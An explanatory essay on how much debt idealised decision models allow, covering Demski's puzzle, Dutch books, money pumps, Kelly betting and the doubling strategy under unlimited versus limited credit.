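# How much debt idealised decision models should allow

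## What is a negative bankroll, and which models depend on one?

Decision theory, probability theory and economics often describe an agent by a single number, the money it can put into bets and trades. The number rises when the agent wins a bet and falls when it loses, and the modeller has to decide what happens at zero. Some models stop the agent there, others let it borrow up to a limit, and many let it owe any amount, often as an unstated assumption. This choice determines which bets the agent can take and, in extreme cases, whether a gambler can make a sure profit from fair coin tosses.

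An agent's *gross wealth* is everything it holds, and its *net wealth* is what it holds minus what it owes. A family with a house worth 300,000 dollars and a mortgage of 250,000 is in debt, but its net wealth is 50,000. Only net wealth can fall below zero. The *debt limit*, or credit line, is the lowest net wealth that a model allows, stated as the amount the agent may owe: a limit of 200 puts the floor at −200. The *bankroll* is the money the agent can use to pay for bets and trades. For an agent whose holdings are all cash,

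bankroll = net wealth + debt limit.

Someone with 30 dollars in hand, 50 dollars of debt and a borrowing limit of 200 dollars has a net wealth of −20 dollars. Her bankroll is 180 dollars, because she can spend the 30 and borrow 150 more. "A negative bankroll" is therefore an imprecise name for negative net wealth, but this does no harm in a model without credit, where bankroll and net wealth are equal.

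A *fair game*, or martingale, is a sequence of bets in which expected wealth after the next bet equals present wealth. Paying 5 dollars for a ticket that returns 10 if a fair coin lands heads is a fair bet. To model whether an agent wants to play, theorists give it a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good the agent finds it. The agent picks the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. An agent whose utility is linear in money values every extra dollar equally and is indifferent to fair bets, while one that values each extra dollar less than the one before turns them down.

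### Demski's puzzle

Abram Demski, a researcher who writes on decision theory, described the difficulty in a 2020 post, *Weird Things About Money*. He wrote that money can go negative, but "just a little". Debtors have many incentives to pay, but if a debtor goes bankrupt, dies or disappears, nobody collects. If the economy were a computer program, he wrote, debt would look like "a big hack". People treat a balance of −500 as an ordinary number for most purposes, but its value to the creditor depends on trust in a particular person. Demski said he had no training in economics. His post lists observations without a worked-out theory, and several of them concern the assumptions of formal models.

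Dutch-book and money-pump arguments tacitly rely on the agent having an infinite bankroll. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. She has then paid $1.20 for a certain dollar. A *money pump* is a similar series of trades. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, but poorer. Both arguments are meant to show that something is wrong with the agent's beliefs or preferences. But Demski pointed out that without an unlimited bankroll, nobody knows whether the agent has enough to take part in the deal.

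The literature gives him good support. In Brad Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, the ideal bettor announces her odds and commits to bets "for stakes of any size". *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), a philosophy blog post critical of the Dutch-book argument, states the argument's first premise in symbols, covering all prices and all stakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, however, Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of this way of reasoning, insisted on limiting the stakes because people may refuse a large bet for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

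*Kelly betting*, by contrast, rules out a negative bankroll. A Kelly bettor chooses stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which gives the highest long-run growth rate. Demski's post describes an investment that triples the stake half the time and loses it all the other half. An agent who maximises expected money stakes everything every round and is almost certainly broke before long, while a Kelly bettor stakes a quarter of her bankroll. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so a Kelly bettor never accepts any chance of reaching zero. The online notes *The Kelly Criterion* give the example of a bettor who stakes her whole bankroll every time on a coin biased in her favour. She has the highest possible expected wealth, but her expected log wealth is minus infinity because any chance of ruin contributes minus infinity to the sum.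 Demski concluded that Kelly betting assumes a finite bankroll and that theorists might have to adjust or abandon it once they let money go negative.

He believed, more tentatively, that many ideas in mechanism design also need an infinite bankroll. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises auctions and other rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. Its usual set-up at least permits an infinite bankroll, because a person's utility is the value she places on the outcome plus a sum of money that can be any real number, however far below zero.

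Some models fall in between, such as the one in *Logical Induction* (2016). In it, a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities act as market prices, and the reasoner fails the test if some efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A trader exploits it when the plausible values of the trader's holdings have a lower bound but no upper bound. A value is plausible if it is consistent with what theorem-provers have established so far. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day *t*, the trader has never risked more than 50 cents times *t*, and gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader may go into debt, and no single limit applies to all traders, but each must have some finite floor.

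Demski's remaining worry is that debt may be too easy to take on. If an agent can always borrow more, spending does not reduce what it can buy, so "everyone should just spend like crazy". He noticed that theorists rarely run into this problem, and he thought this was because their models equate money with utility, so the agent values money for itself. A balance of −1,000 is then worse than −900, regardless of what either would buy. The problem remains for an agent who values money for what it can get.

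The philosophical literature contains both kinds of agent. To repair the Dutch-book argument, David Christensen restricted one of its premises in 2004 to "simple agents", who care only about money and value it linearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes someone who has 4 dollars and needs 2 of them for the bus. He might accept either of two 2-dollar wagers for a chance to buy a newspaper but refuse both together, because he might then have to walk home. Two bets that are acceptable separately therefore need not be acceptable together. A 2-dollar loan for the fare would remove his reason for refusing, at least until he had to repay it.

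That last clause shows where Demski's distinction goes too far. Even if money is valued only for what it buys, a negative balance makes sense when someone will collect the debt. Spending into debt is free only if nobody ever collects. A student who must repay 5,000 dollars out of next year's wages, for example, will have less to spend on rent and groceries that year.

Commenters under the post doubted that there was much of a puzzle. One thought that only a mathematician would object to a lack of absolute guarantees, "a quite normal attribute to encounter in the real world". Another said that the hack was the step from cash to broader measures of money that include bank deposits, since cash itself cannot go negative. Demski had also speculated that shortages of money would disappear if people could reliably manufacture it through debt, and that one should make negative balances as easy as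 possible, "but not too much". A commenter replied that central banks already know how to create money, and that their difficulty is choosing how much. A further reply held that "Zero is not special in this world" and that debt is no more a hack than money is, since both are claims on an uncertain future.

The point about missing guarantees is true of the world but does not help a modeller much. A theorem about agents who always pay does not cover a debtor who pays 60 cents on the dollar unless the model includes default. The remark about zero is more useful because it can be made exact.

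### Moving the zero

Suppose Ann has 100 dollars and cannot borrow, while Ben has nothing but a credit line of 100 dollars. Each can lose 100 dollars before having to stop, so if they are offered the same bets, they can afford exactly the same plans. Subtracting 100 from every balance in Ann's model, including her lowest allowed balance, gives Ben's model.

An agent with net wealth *w* and debt limit *L* can afford a bet that might lose *x* whenever *w* − *x* ≥ −*L*, or equivalently *x* ≤ *w* + *L*. Subtracting 100 from every wealth label changes *w* to *w* − 100 and *L* to *L* + 100, so their sum is unchanged. Preferences are also unchanged if each new label keeps the utility of the old one, so that −30 now has the utility that 70 had before. Fair bets remain fair because present wealth and expected wealth both shift by 100. We therefore can't learn anything from the minus sign alone; we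 need to know how far the agent is from its debt limit and what happens there.

The same arithmetic appears in betting-based statistics, where a bettor tests a hypothesis by gambling against it and the winnings measure the evidence that it is false. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) treats borrowing as a transformation of the bettor's wealth. If a strategy would turn 1 unit into *W*, a bettor who borrows *b* more and plays the same strategy with the larger sum has (1 + *b*)*W* − *b* after subtracting the loan. Writing ρ for *b*/(1 + *b*), this equals (*W* − ρ)/(1 − ρ), so borrowing subtracts a constant from wealth and then changes the unit. With *b* = 1, net wealth is 2*W* − 1, so a rise from 1 to 1.5 becomes a rise to 2, and a fall to 0.5 becomes a fall to 0. The paper's bettor uses the loan only at steps where the worst next result of the original strategy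 would stay above ρ, and otherwise places the original bet, so its net wealth never goes negative.

Relabelling a balance can change how much a Kelly bettor stakes. With 200 dollars and a floor at zero, she puts a quarter of her money, 50 dollars, into the investment that triples or fails. If her balance is relabelled 100 and her floor −100, her situation is the same, but applying the formula to the new balance gives a stake of 25 dollars. To get the original stake, she has to measure her wealth from the floor. Whether she should do so when the credit line is a real loan that she must repay depends on the nature of the loan and can't be settled by relabelling. The problem doesn't affect the definition of exploitation in *Logical Induction*, because a quantity with a lower bound still has one after a shift of 100.

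Relabelling also cannot make an infinite debt limit finite. Raising the floor by 100, or by a billion, still leaves the agent infinitely far above it. Ann and Ben are much more like each other than either is like an agent with unlimited credit, but classifying models by whether they "allow negative money" would wrongly group Ben with that agent.

Ann and Ben are interchangeable while the betting lasts, but their lives may be quite different after they hit the floor. Ann, having lost everything, owes nobody and keeps her next pay cheque. Ben owes his to his lender, though he may decide not to pay.

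Even in ordinary life, whether someone's wealth is negative depends on what is counted. *The Kelly Criterion* mentions that Bernoulli, who proposed the logarithm as a measure of what wealth is worth to its owner, included things like "productive capacity" in wealth. A graduate with no savings and a 20,000-dollar loan has a net wealth of −20,000 dollars if her future earnings are excluded, but 980,000 dollars if they are included at a present value of a million.

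### Four ways in which a debt can be unrealistic

If a negative balance is not itself the problem, the complaint that a model allows "unrealistic" debt needs to be more specific. "Unrealistic" can refer to at least four different problems, and a debt can have one without the others.

With unlimited credit, a gambler can turn a series of fair bets into a sure profit by doubling the stake after every loss until the first win. The lender has little to complain about, because the gambler eventually wins with probability one and repays. The defect is in the model, which allows a sure profit from bets that are worth nothing on average. A *Ponzi scheme*, which pays old debts with new borrowing for ever, raises a similar objection, since the borrower consumes something and never gives anything up for it.

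An agent may also be unable to repay in some states of the world. Suppose a farmer with no other assets owes 30 at the end of the season, and earns 50 after a good harvest and 10 after a bad one. She can cover the debt on average, but not after a bad harvest. This doesn't give her free money, and a lender may accept the risk if she pays enough interest in good years, but a model in which she always repays in full assumes something impossible.

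Sometimes the agent is able to repay but chooses not to. *A Stochastic Model of Optimal Debt Management and Bankruptcy* (2016) sets up a game between a borrower and a pool of lenders. The borrower declares bankruptcy once the ratio of debt to income reaches a threshold, beyond which servicing the debt is worse for the borrower than going bankrupt. The lenders then recover between none and all of what they lent, depending on the threshold. The borrower's incentive to repay limits debt in this model, so a harsher penalty for bankruptcy can support a larger debt on the same income.

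Finally, the debt may exceed what lenders have. Suppose an heir is certain to inherit a billion dollars next year and the courts will force him to pay his debts, but the savers in his country own only ten million dollars between them. He could and would repay a loan of 500 million, but nobody can make it. The same problem arises when someone wins a bet, because the opponent has to find the money. A commenter on *Weird Things About Money* noted that the arguments for maximising expected value assume that infinite value is possible, which is no more realistic than infinite debt.

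By these standards, all four complaints apply to a bettor who takes on stakes of any size. The complaint about free money does not apply to the traders in *Logical Induction*, because a doubling gambler's possible losses have no lower bound, so doubling does not count as exploitation. The other three do not apply either, because the definition includes no income for repaying debts, no temptation to default and no lender.

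## What goes wrong if a gambler can borrow without limit?

A gambler with no money but unlimited credit bets 1 dollar on a fair coin. She doubles her stake after every loss and stops at her first win. After *n* losses she owes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 dollars. Her next stake is 2ⁿ dollars, so a win clears the debt and leaves her 1 dollar ahead. After three losses, for example, she owes 7 dollars, and winning the fourth bet brings in 8.

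The chance of losing *n* tosses in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so she wins sooner or later with probability one. On average it takes her only two tosses. But suppose she has to quit after *n* tosses, win or lose. She then gains 1 dollar with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and loses 2ⁿ − 1 dollars with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so her expected profit is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) × 1 − 2⁻ⁿ × (2ⁿ − 1) = 0.

A gambler who doubles the stake after each loss has an expected profit of zero, whether the limit is one toss or a million. With no limit on the number of tosses, the expected profit jumps to 1 dollar. McDonald (2006) does both calculations in *Notes on Doubling Strategies* and comments, "Infinity plays a strange role here!"

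### Where the extra dollar comes from

The *optional stopping theorem* says when a gambler in a fair game cannot gain on average by choosing when to quit. Her rule for quitting may depend on past tosses but not on future ones. According to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), her expected final wealth equals her starting wealth if any one of these conditions holds:

- She always quits by some fixed toss.
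- She is certain to quit eventually, and until then her wealth stays within fixed bounds.
- The expected number of tosses is finite, and no toss changes her wealth by more than some fixed amount.

The doubling gambler meets none of these conditions. Her losing run can be any length, her debt has no limit, and although she makes only two tosses on average, her stakes have no cap.

McDonald gives a plainer version, in which the game stays fair if the player is certain to stop eventually and the expected value of the largest amount she has at risk is finite. Doubling violates the second condition. The gambler wins on toss *n* with probability 2⁻ⁿ, having just staked 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars, so the expected size of her last stake is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite.

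A more general form of the theorem shows where the missing dollar goes. It requires, among other things, that the contribution to expected wealth from games still unfinished after *n* tosses approach zero as *n* grows. With doubling, an unfinished game has probability 2⁻ⁿ and a debt of 2ⁿ − 1, so its contribution is −(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which approaches −1 instead. At any finite *n*, this expected debt cancels the expected winnings. In the unlimited game it disappears from the sum, because a game that never finishes has probability zero.

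McDonald also warns that a positive expected value does not mean that a risk-averse investor would play. Suppose an investor's utility from a profit of *x* dollars is −2⁻ˣ, so each extra dollar lost hurts more than the last. Not playing gives her −1. If she may double for at most one, two or three tosses, her expected utility is about −1.25, −2.4 and −16.4, and it keeps falling with each added toss. The unlimited game guarantees her a dollar, for a utility of −0.5. She would turn down every finite version but accept the infinite one, so the infinite game is a poor guide even to very long finite games.

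### A finite debt limit

If the gambler can borrow at most 1,023 dollars, she can cover ten stakes. She wins 1 dollar with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023 dollars with probability 1/1,024, so her expected profit is zero. Her prospects would be the same with 1,023 dollars in cash and no credit, because only the amount she can lose matters. Scientific American's *The Gambling Strategy That's Guaranteed to Make Money* gives a smaller example, in which a gambler with 7 dollars wants to reach 8. He succeeds with probability 7/8 and otherwise loses all 7 dollars.

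With 1,023 dollars of credit, no staking plan gives a gambler a better chance of winning a dollar on fair bets than doubling does. If she can never fall more than *L* dollars below her starting point, her average profit from fair bets is at most zero, however she varies the stakes and however long she plays. Suppose she ends at least 1 dollar ahead with probability *p*. Otherwise she loses at most *L*, so her average profit is at least *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This cannot exceed zero, so *p* is at most *L*/(*L* + 1). For a limit of 1,023 dollars, that is 1,023/1,024, which is exactly what doubling achieves, with an average of one failure in 1,024 attempts.

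Credit that grows with the gambler's wealth does not make success certain either. *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) analyses a game in which a gambler with leverage ratio *L* tries to multiply her money by *m*. Her best plan is to build up her money in small steps, so that she has more to borrow against, and her chance of success approaches m^(−1/L). Her chance of doubling her money is one half without leverage (*L* = 1) and about 93% with *L* = 10. The game is still fair, so her gains and losses must balance on average. If she starts with 1 dollar, she owes about 13 dollars on average when she fails.

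Real casinos do not offer fair bets. On a single-zero roulette wheel, a bet on red wins on 18 of the 37 numbers. *The martingale index* (Dimitrov and Shafer, 2025) gives the expected profit from up to *n* doublings as 1 − (38/37)ⁿ. With up to ten stakes, the gambler loses about 0.31 dollars on average. She stakes a total of 11.3 dollars on average, and the house keeps a 37th of it.

| Stakes she can afford | Debt limit (dollars) | Chance of losing it all, fair coin | Chance of losing it all, roulette | Average profit, roulette |
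|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 28 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 784 | −0.31 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 615,000 | −0.70 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 in 482 million | −1.23 |

More credit makes the roulette player more likely to win but poorer on average. With no limit, she would be certain to win a dollar, even though every increase to a larger finite limit makes the strategy worse.

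Table limits usually stop her much sooner. Dimitrov and Shafer report that casinos capped bets at no more than 100 times the minimum in the early 19th century and 1,000 times in the late 20th. The lower cap allows seven stakes, the last of them 64. The higher one allows ten, since the tenth stake is 512 and the eleventh would be 1,024. (They say that it already rules out ten, but this compares the cap with the total loss of 1,023 instead of the largest single bet.)

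A gambler who doubles her bet after each loss can easily overlook the rare large loss. Dimitrov and Shafer calculate her return by dividing her gain by the money she actually put down. If she makes up to ten fair bets, starting at 1 dollar, her return averages 61% over many attempts, although her average gain is zero. A win on the first toss counts as a return of 100% on 1 dollar, while the loss of 1,023 dollars counts as only −100%. Dimitrov and Shafer mention Nick Leeson, whose trading ruined Barings Bank in 1995. Before he turned to fraud, he got out of trouble by repeatedly doubling his bets.

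### Buying near-certainty at bad odds

Enough credit can make a losing bet look safe. In *Bet doubling in gambling and investing*, Chapman and Getzen (2011) study gamblers and investors who double their stakes with borrowed money. They find that enough credit makes winning as probable as one likes, even at unfavourable odds, but that the expected profit at those odds is negative.

The amount needed depends heavily on the odds. If each bet fails with probability *q*, the chance of losing *n* in a row is *q*ⁿ. To keep this chance below one in a thousand, a gambler who wants to win 1 dollar needs 1,023 dollars if the coin is fair, 2,047 if each bet fails 51% of the time, and 262,143 if each bet fails two times in three.

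Chapman's (2010) doctoral dissertation, *Risk, Return and Credit*, works through an earlier version of the model for a firm that wants to make 1 million dollars and has funds of 1,024 million, enough for ten rounds. If its ventures succeed 51% of the time, the firm reaches its target with probability 0.9992 and has an expected profit of about 183,000 dollars. At 49%, the probability is still 0.9988, but the firm has an expected loss of about 219,000 dollars. Someone comparing a thousand firms of each kind would expect roughly one failure in each group and could hardly tell the good business from the bad one.

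Splitting the target into smaller pieces doesn't help a speculator when the odds are bad. With funds of 16 units and a 25% chance of success per bet, Chapman finds that a speculator who starts by staking 1 unit gains that unit 68% of the time. If he tries to win it in 32 separate series, each starting from a stake of 1/32, he succeeds only 8% of the time. Smaller stakes keep him betting longer, and each extra bet is at bad odds. At favourable odds, small stakes help because the extra bets are in his favour.

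So far the firm pays all its losses. The limited-liability extension lets it stop paying once its own money is gone, and Chapman and Getzen find that a gambler can then expect a profit even from bets that lose money on average. In the dissertation's example, the firm has 500 million dollars of its own and 524 million of credit. At a 49% success rate, limited liability turns an expected loss of 219,000 dollars into an expected profit of about 404,000. The 623,000 dollar improvement comes from the lenders, who lose 523 million with probability 0.0012, an average loss of the same amount. Limited liability doesn't always make the expected result a profit. If the ventures succeed only 33% of the time, the firm still expects to lose 8.1 million, and it would break even only if its own money made up no more than about 54 million of the same total funds.

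Interest can make doubling unprofitable. In the dissertation, interest of 0.005% a round on a 500-million-dollar credit line turns the 51% firm's expected profit of 183,000 dollars into a loss of 67,000. But that calculation charges interest on the whole line for all ten rounds, even if the firm wins in the first. If interest were charged only for the rounds played, about two on average, it would cost about 49,000 dollars and leave a profit. It is safer to conclude, as the 2011 paper does, that doubling is ill-advised when credit is expensive relative to the chance of winning.

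### Debt, time or the other party?

The unlimited game requires unlimited credit and time, and someone to take the other side of every bet. We can remove these conditions one at a time to see which one causes the problem.

Even if the gambler may borrow any amount, limiting the number of tosses makes the game fair again, as the calculation for *n* tosses showed. The limit can also be unknown in advance. Scientific American points out that a gambler with unlimited money could still die before she wins. Suppose she has a 1% chance of dying after each losing toss, before she can make the next. She then wins her dollar with probability 100/101 and dies in debt with probability 1/101, owing 100 dollars on average in that case. Her expected profit is therefore zero, although no particular toss is certain to be her last.

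A rich opponent does not make up for a gambler's lack of credit. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman imagines an "infinitely wealthy friend" who matches any bet on a coin biased in the gambler's favour. A gambler who stakes everything on every toss still almost certainly goes bankrupt.

The doubling strategy works even if the opponent starts with only 1 dollar. After *n* losses the gambler has paid the opponent 2ⁿ − 1 dollars, so the opponent holds 2ⁿ, exactly enough to match her next stake. The opponent can therefore cover every bet, and eventually loses the original dollar with probability one. The lender, however, needs unlimited funds, because he must be able to advance 2ⁿ − 1 dollars for every possible *n*. If he has only 1,023 dollars, the gambler in effect has a debt limit of 1,023 dollars.

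Some statements of the theorem limit both winnings and debt, which hides the difference between the two limits. *The Martingale Stopping Theorem* gives a version by Doyle and Snell in which the world contains a finite amount of money, and a player must stop after winning all of it or going into debt by that amount. The doubling gambler is never more than a dollar ahead, so the limit on debt is what stops her. A LessWrong post, *optional stopping*, likewise shows that a fair game is worth nothing when both bankrolls are finite. For any division of the fixed total between the players, the value of playing on is the average of the values at the two neighbouring divisions, so the values lie on a straight line. The value is zero at both ends of the line, where one player has everything and the game is over, so it is zero everywhere between them.

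According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, doubling down works because there is no limit on how long the gambler may play or how much she may lose, and either limit would stop it from working. A modeller can therefore solve the problem by limiting either debt or time. A debt limit is usually the better choice, because it lets the modeller keep an unlimited horizon. A deadline helps only if it also limits the number of bets. *Deep Learning for Asset Bubbles Detection* (2020) notes that a gambler who can bet infinitely fast could fit the whole doubling strategy into a finite time.

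## Do Dutch books and money pumps need an unlimited bankroll?

Demski claims that Dutch books and money pumps need an unlimited bankroll. We can test this by adding up the money each argument requires. A bettor who pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, needs $1.20 if she pays in advance. If the seller lets her settle both bets at the end, she needs only 20 cents, because one of the tickets is certain to pay $1.

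The sums are just as small for a bettor whose confidence is too low. Someone who gives rain and no rain a 40% chance each will sell both tickets for 80 cents in total and later pay out a dollar, so she needs 20 cents of her own. If she has to cover each ticket separately, she needs 60 cents on top of each 40-cent price, or $1.20 in all.

Whoever sets up the book can also choose the size of the tickets. A bettor with 12 cents can buy two tickets at 6 cents each, get 10 cents back, and lose 2 cents. A particular deal may be too expensive for a particular agent, as Demski rightly says, but any agent with these beliefs and some money can afford a smaller version, at least until the stakes reach the smallest coin. She needs an infinite bankroll only if she must accept every stake, as Armendt's ideal bettor does. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, use a weaker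 assumption, that the agent finds bets at her prices fair when the stakes are small enough.

### Dividing the loss by the escrow

Prices are incoherent if they allow a Dutch book, and Schervish and colleagues wanted to measure how incoherent they are. The size of the sure loss is a poor measure because it doubles whenever the exploiter doubles the stakes. They therefore divide it by the *escrow*, the money that would cover the most a party could lose on each bet. The bettor on rain can lose 60 cents on each ticket, so her rate of incoherence is

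0.20 / (0.60 + 0.60) = 1/6.

With $100 tickets, the loss and the escrow are both 100 times larger, so the rate is still 1/6. The rate doesn't depend on her bankroll either. If she must cover each bet separately, an exploiter can take a sixth of whatever she has, which is $5 out of $30 or $5 million out of $30 million. Each repetition of the book takes a sixth of what remains, so she keeps getting poorer without ever reaching zero. After ten rounds she has about $4.85 of her $30.

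The measure works only if the escrow covers each bet separately. If Schervish and colleagues let the bettor set the winnings on one ticket against the losses on the other, her escrow would be 20 cents, the same as her sure loss. The rate would then be 1 both for her and for someone who paid only $1.01 for the pair.

There are other reasonable ways to measure the size of the bets. The exploiter risks 40 cents on each ticket, and dividing the bettor's guaranteed loss by the exploiter's total escrow gives a rate of 1/4. Dividing it by the face value of the two tickets gives 1/10. The choice of measure changes the rate, but no measure makes an incoherent bettor coherent or depends on how rich she is.

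Schervish and colleagues also apply the measure to a statistician who always tests at the 5% level, accepting a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the default hypothesis however precise her data are. Her preferences between tests imply prices for bets on that hypothesis. In one example, she would buy a dollar ticket at 72.17 cents when the standard deviation of the data is 1, and sell one at 69.75 cents when it is 2. Doing both loses her 2.42 cents. The escrow is 72.17 cents for the purchase and 30.25 cents for the sale, so she loses 2.4% of the total. The trades that exploit her most raise this rate to 8.3%, half the rate of the bettor on rain. We can make this comparison without knowing either person's bankroll.

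The escrow measure gives an odd result when a bet has no uncertainty. Someone who pays $1.01 for a guaranteed dollar has a rate of 1, and so does someone who pays $5 for it, because in each case the sure loss is also the most the buyer can lose. Dividing the sure loss by the bet's face value instead gives rates of 0.01 and 4.

### How many times must the pump run?

A money pump needs even less money than a Dutch book. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a dean who offers a job candidate three contracts. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 dollars to a full professorship at 5,000 because it pays more. He prefers an associate professorship at 5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each is more prestigious. The dean charges 20 dollars for each swap. After three swaps the candidate has his original offer back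 and is 60 dollars poorer.

A money-pump argument needs only one payment. Gustafsson defines it as an argument in which someone with full knowledge of the situation pays for something he could have kept for free. The first two swaps can be free. A pump that ran forever would need an unlimited bankroll. If the candidate has 200 dollars, the dean can collect ten fees before the money runs out.

The simple money pump also fails against a candidate who looks ahead, however much money he has. He can see that if he swaps the assistant post for the associate post, he will then pay to return to the full professorship. So at the second swap he is really choosing between the assistant post and the full professorship minus a fee. He prefers the assistant post, so he stops there and pays nothing.

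Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump works even against a candidate who looks ahead. The dean begins by offering to let him keep the full professorship for a small fee. If he refuses, the dean offers the associate post in exchange for it, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. We can work backwards from the last offer:

1. At the last offer, he would take the assistant post, which he prefers to the full professorship.
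2. At the second offer, refusing would therefore leave him with the assistant post. He prefers the associate post, so he would accept it.
3. At the first offer, refusing would therefore leave him with the associate post. He prefers the full professorship even after a small fee, so he pays.

He has paid for a contract that he could have kept by refusing every offer. The pump has run once and collected one fee.

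The fee can be tiny. Gustafsson assumes only that someone who prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up something to get it. The fee doesn't have to be money, as long as it makes the candidate worse off in some way he cares about. If he has no money, he could do an hour of dull committee work instead.

Gustafsson also describes a ruinous version, in which the agent pays more than a million dollars in the first step. The agent needs that much money, and his preferences must stay cyclic when the dean adds small sums to the options. Repeating the dean's original scheme also requires the preferences to stay cyclic as the fees add up. A candidate who has spent most of his savings on fees may start to care more about salary than prestige, which would break the cycle. The argument against cyclic preferences uses neither the ruinous version nor repetition.

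Gustafsson assumes that if some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. His argument therefore doesn't need to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. It doesn't matter if the agent would lose only a penny, never meets such a dean, or has no money when he meets one. Critics can reject Gustafsson's assumption, but it doesn't require anyone to have unlimited credit. But if we want a practical reason to avoid cyclic preferences, repetition matters, and a small bankroll limits the damage.

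### Small stakes and lottery tickets

Large bets are a poor guide to beliefs because people also dislike risk. Suppose a bettor has $100 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. She would pay up to $6.70 to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses $50, but less than a tenth of a cent to avoid one that wins or loses 50 cents. Dividing the stake by 100 divides the amount she would pay to avoid the risk by about 10,000, but it divides the sure loss from a Dutch book by only 100. At small stakes, the sure loss is therefore much larger than any adjustment she makes for risk.

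De Finetti limited the stakes for this reason. He recognised that a Dutch-book argument assumes that bets which are each fair to the agent are also fair to her when combined. According to *Beyond Finite Additivity*, he called this assumption "the hypothesis of rigidity with respect to risk". The man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus violates it when he refuses to combine two 2-dollar wagers. He could safely combine two 50-cent wagers, since he would have at least 3 dollars left. But if he had exactly 2 dollars, even a one-cent wager could leave him without the bus fare.

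Bets can also be too small. A commenter under *Weird Things About Money* pointed out that every bet has some fixed overhead, such as the effort of deciding whether it is a good deal, which matters most when the stakes are low. Another described a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone always turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $10.10, however rich she is, only because of the shape of her utility function. She must then also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining all the money in the world. Few people would do that, so they probably refuse the small bet for some other reason. A useful stake is therefore large enough to be worth the trouble but small enough to have little effect on the bettor's life.

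In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith proposed letting people bet with lottery tickets instead of money. Suppose a bettor holds 500 of the 1,000 tickets for a single prize. Each ticket adds a thousandth to her chance of winning, so if she maximises expected utility, every ticket is worth the same to her however she values money. She gives 60 tickets for a claim to 100 if it rains, and another 60 for a claim to 100 if it doesn't. Either way, she gives up 120 tickets and gets 100 back, which reduces her chance of the prize from 50% to 48%.

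Her holdings are now her probability of winning the prize. This must be between zero and one, so her bankroll cannot be negative, but the Dutch book still works. However, the method assumes that she cares about chances in the way expected utility theory requires. It also works badly if the prize is worth more to her in some of the circumstances she is betting on, as an umbrella would be if she were betting on rain.

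Dutch book arguments that use small stakes or lottery tickets do not show that an agent must value money linearly. To show that, they would have to assume that she accepts bets at her own odds for every stake she can afford. A bettor with 100 dollars would then have to regard a coin flip for the whole 100 as fair, but someone who dislikes risk does not. Coherence at small stakes does not determine how an agent should respond to that bet.

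Money pumps don't supply the missing step either. Selling insurance to a risk-averse agent is not a money pump, though Demski mentions the argument that it exploits her. If the square-root bettor pays 6 dollars to escape the 50-dollar coin flip, she gets something she could not have had for free. A pump would require someone to make her take the coin flip back, and she would refuse. A commenter called the premium "a price you pay for stability". Demski concluded that money-pump arguments allow logarithmic utility, and unlimited credit would not change that.

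### Infinitely many bets

Large sums become important when there are infinitely many bets. McGee (1999), in *An airtight Dutch book*, constructed a series of bets that threatens even an agent whose beliefs obey all the rules of probability. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, gives this version, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails:

- Bet 1 wins 3 dollars if the first toss is tails and loses 1 dollar if it is heads.
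- Bet 2 loses 4 dollars if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins 12 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 loses 12 dollars if the first tails comes on toss 2 and wins 32 if it comes on toss 3.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and an agent is offered an endless series of bets on when the first tails will come. On the first bet, she wins 3 dollars if it comes on toss 1 and loses 1 dollar otherwise. On the second, she loses 4 dollars if it comes on toss 1 and wins 12 if it comes on toss 2. On the third, she loses 12 dollars if it comes on toss 2 and wins 32 if it comes on toss 3. Later bets follow the same pattern, and every bet after the first is void in all other cases. Each bet has an expected profit of 1 dollar, but an agent who takes all of them loses a dollar whatever happens. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, she loses 1 dollar on the first bet, wins 12 on the second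 and loses 12 on the third.

The first *n* bets together lose her 1 dollar, unless the first tails comes on toss *n*, in which case she gains (*n* + 1)2ⁿ − 1 dollars.

| Bets taken | Chance of a gain | Size of the gain (dollars) | Worst loss if settled together | Money needed to cover each bet separately | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
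| 3 | 1 in 8 | 31 | 1 | 17 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 11,263 | 1 | 9,217 | 10 |
| All | none | none | 1 | unlimited | −1 |

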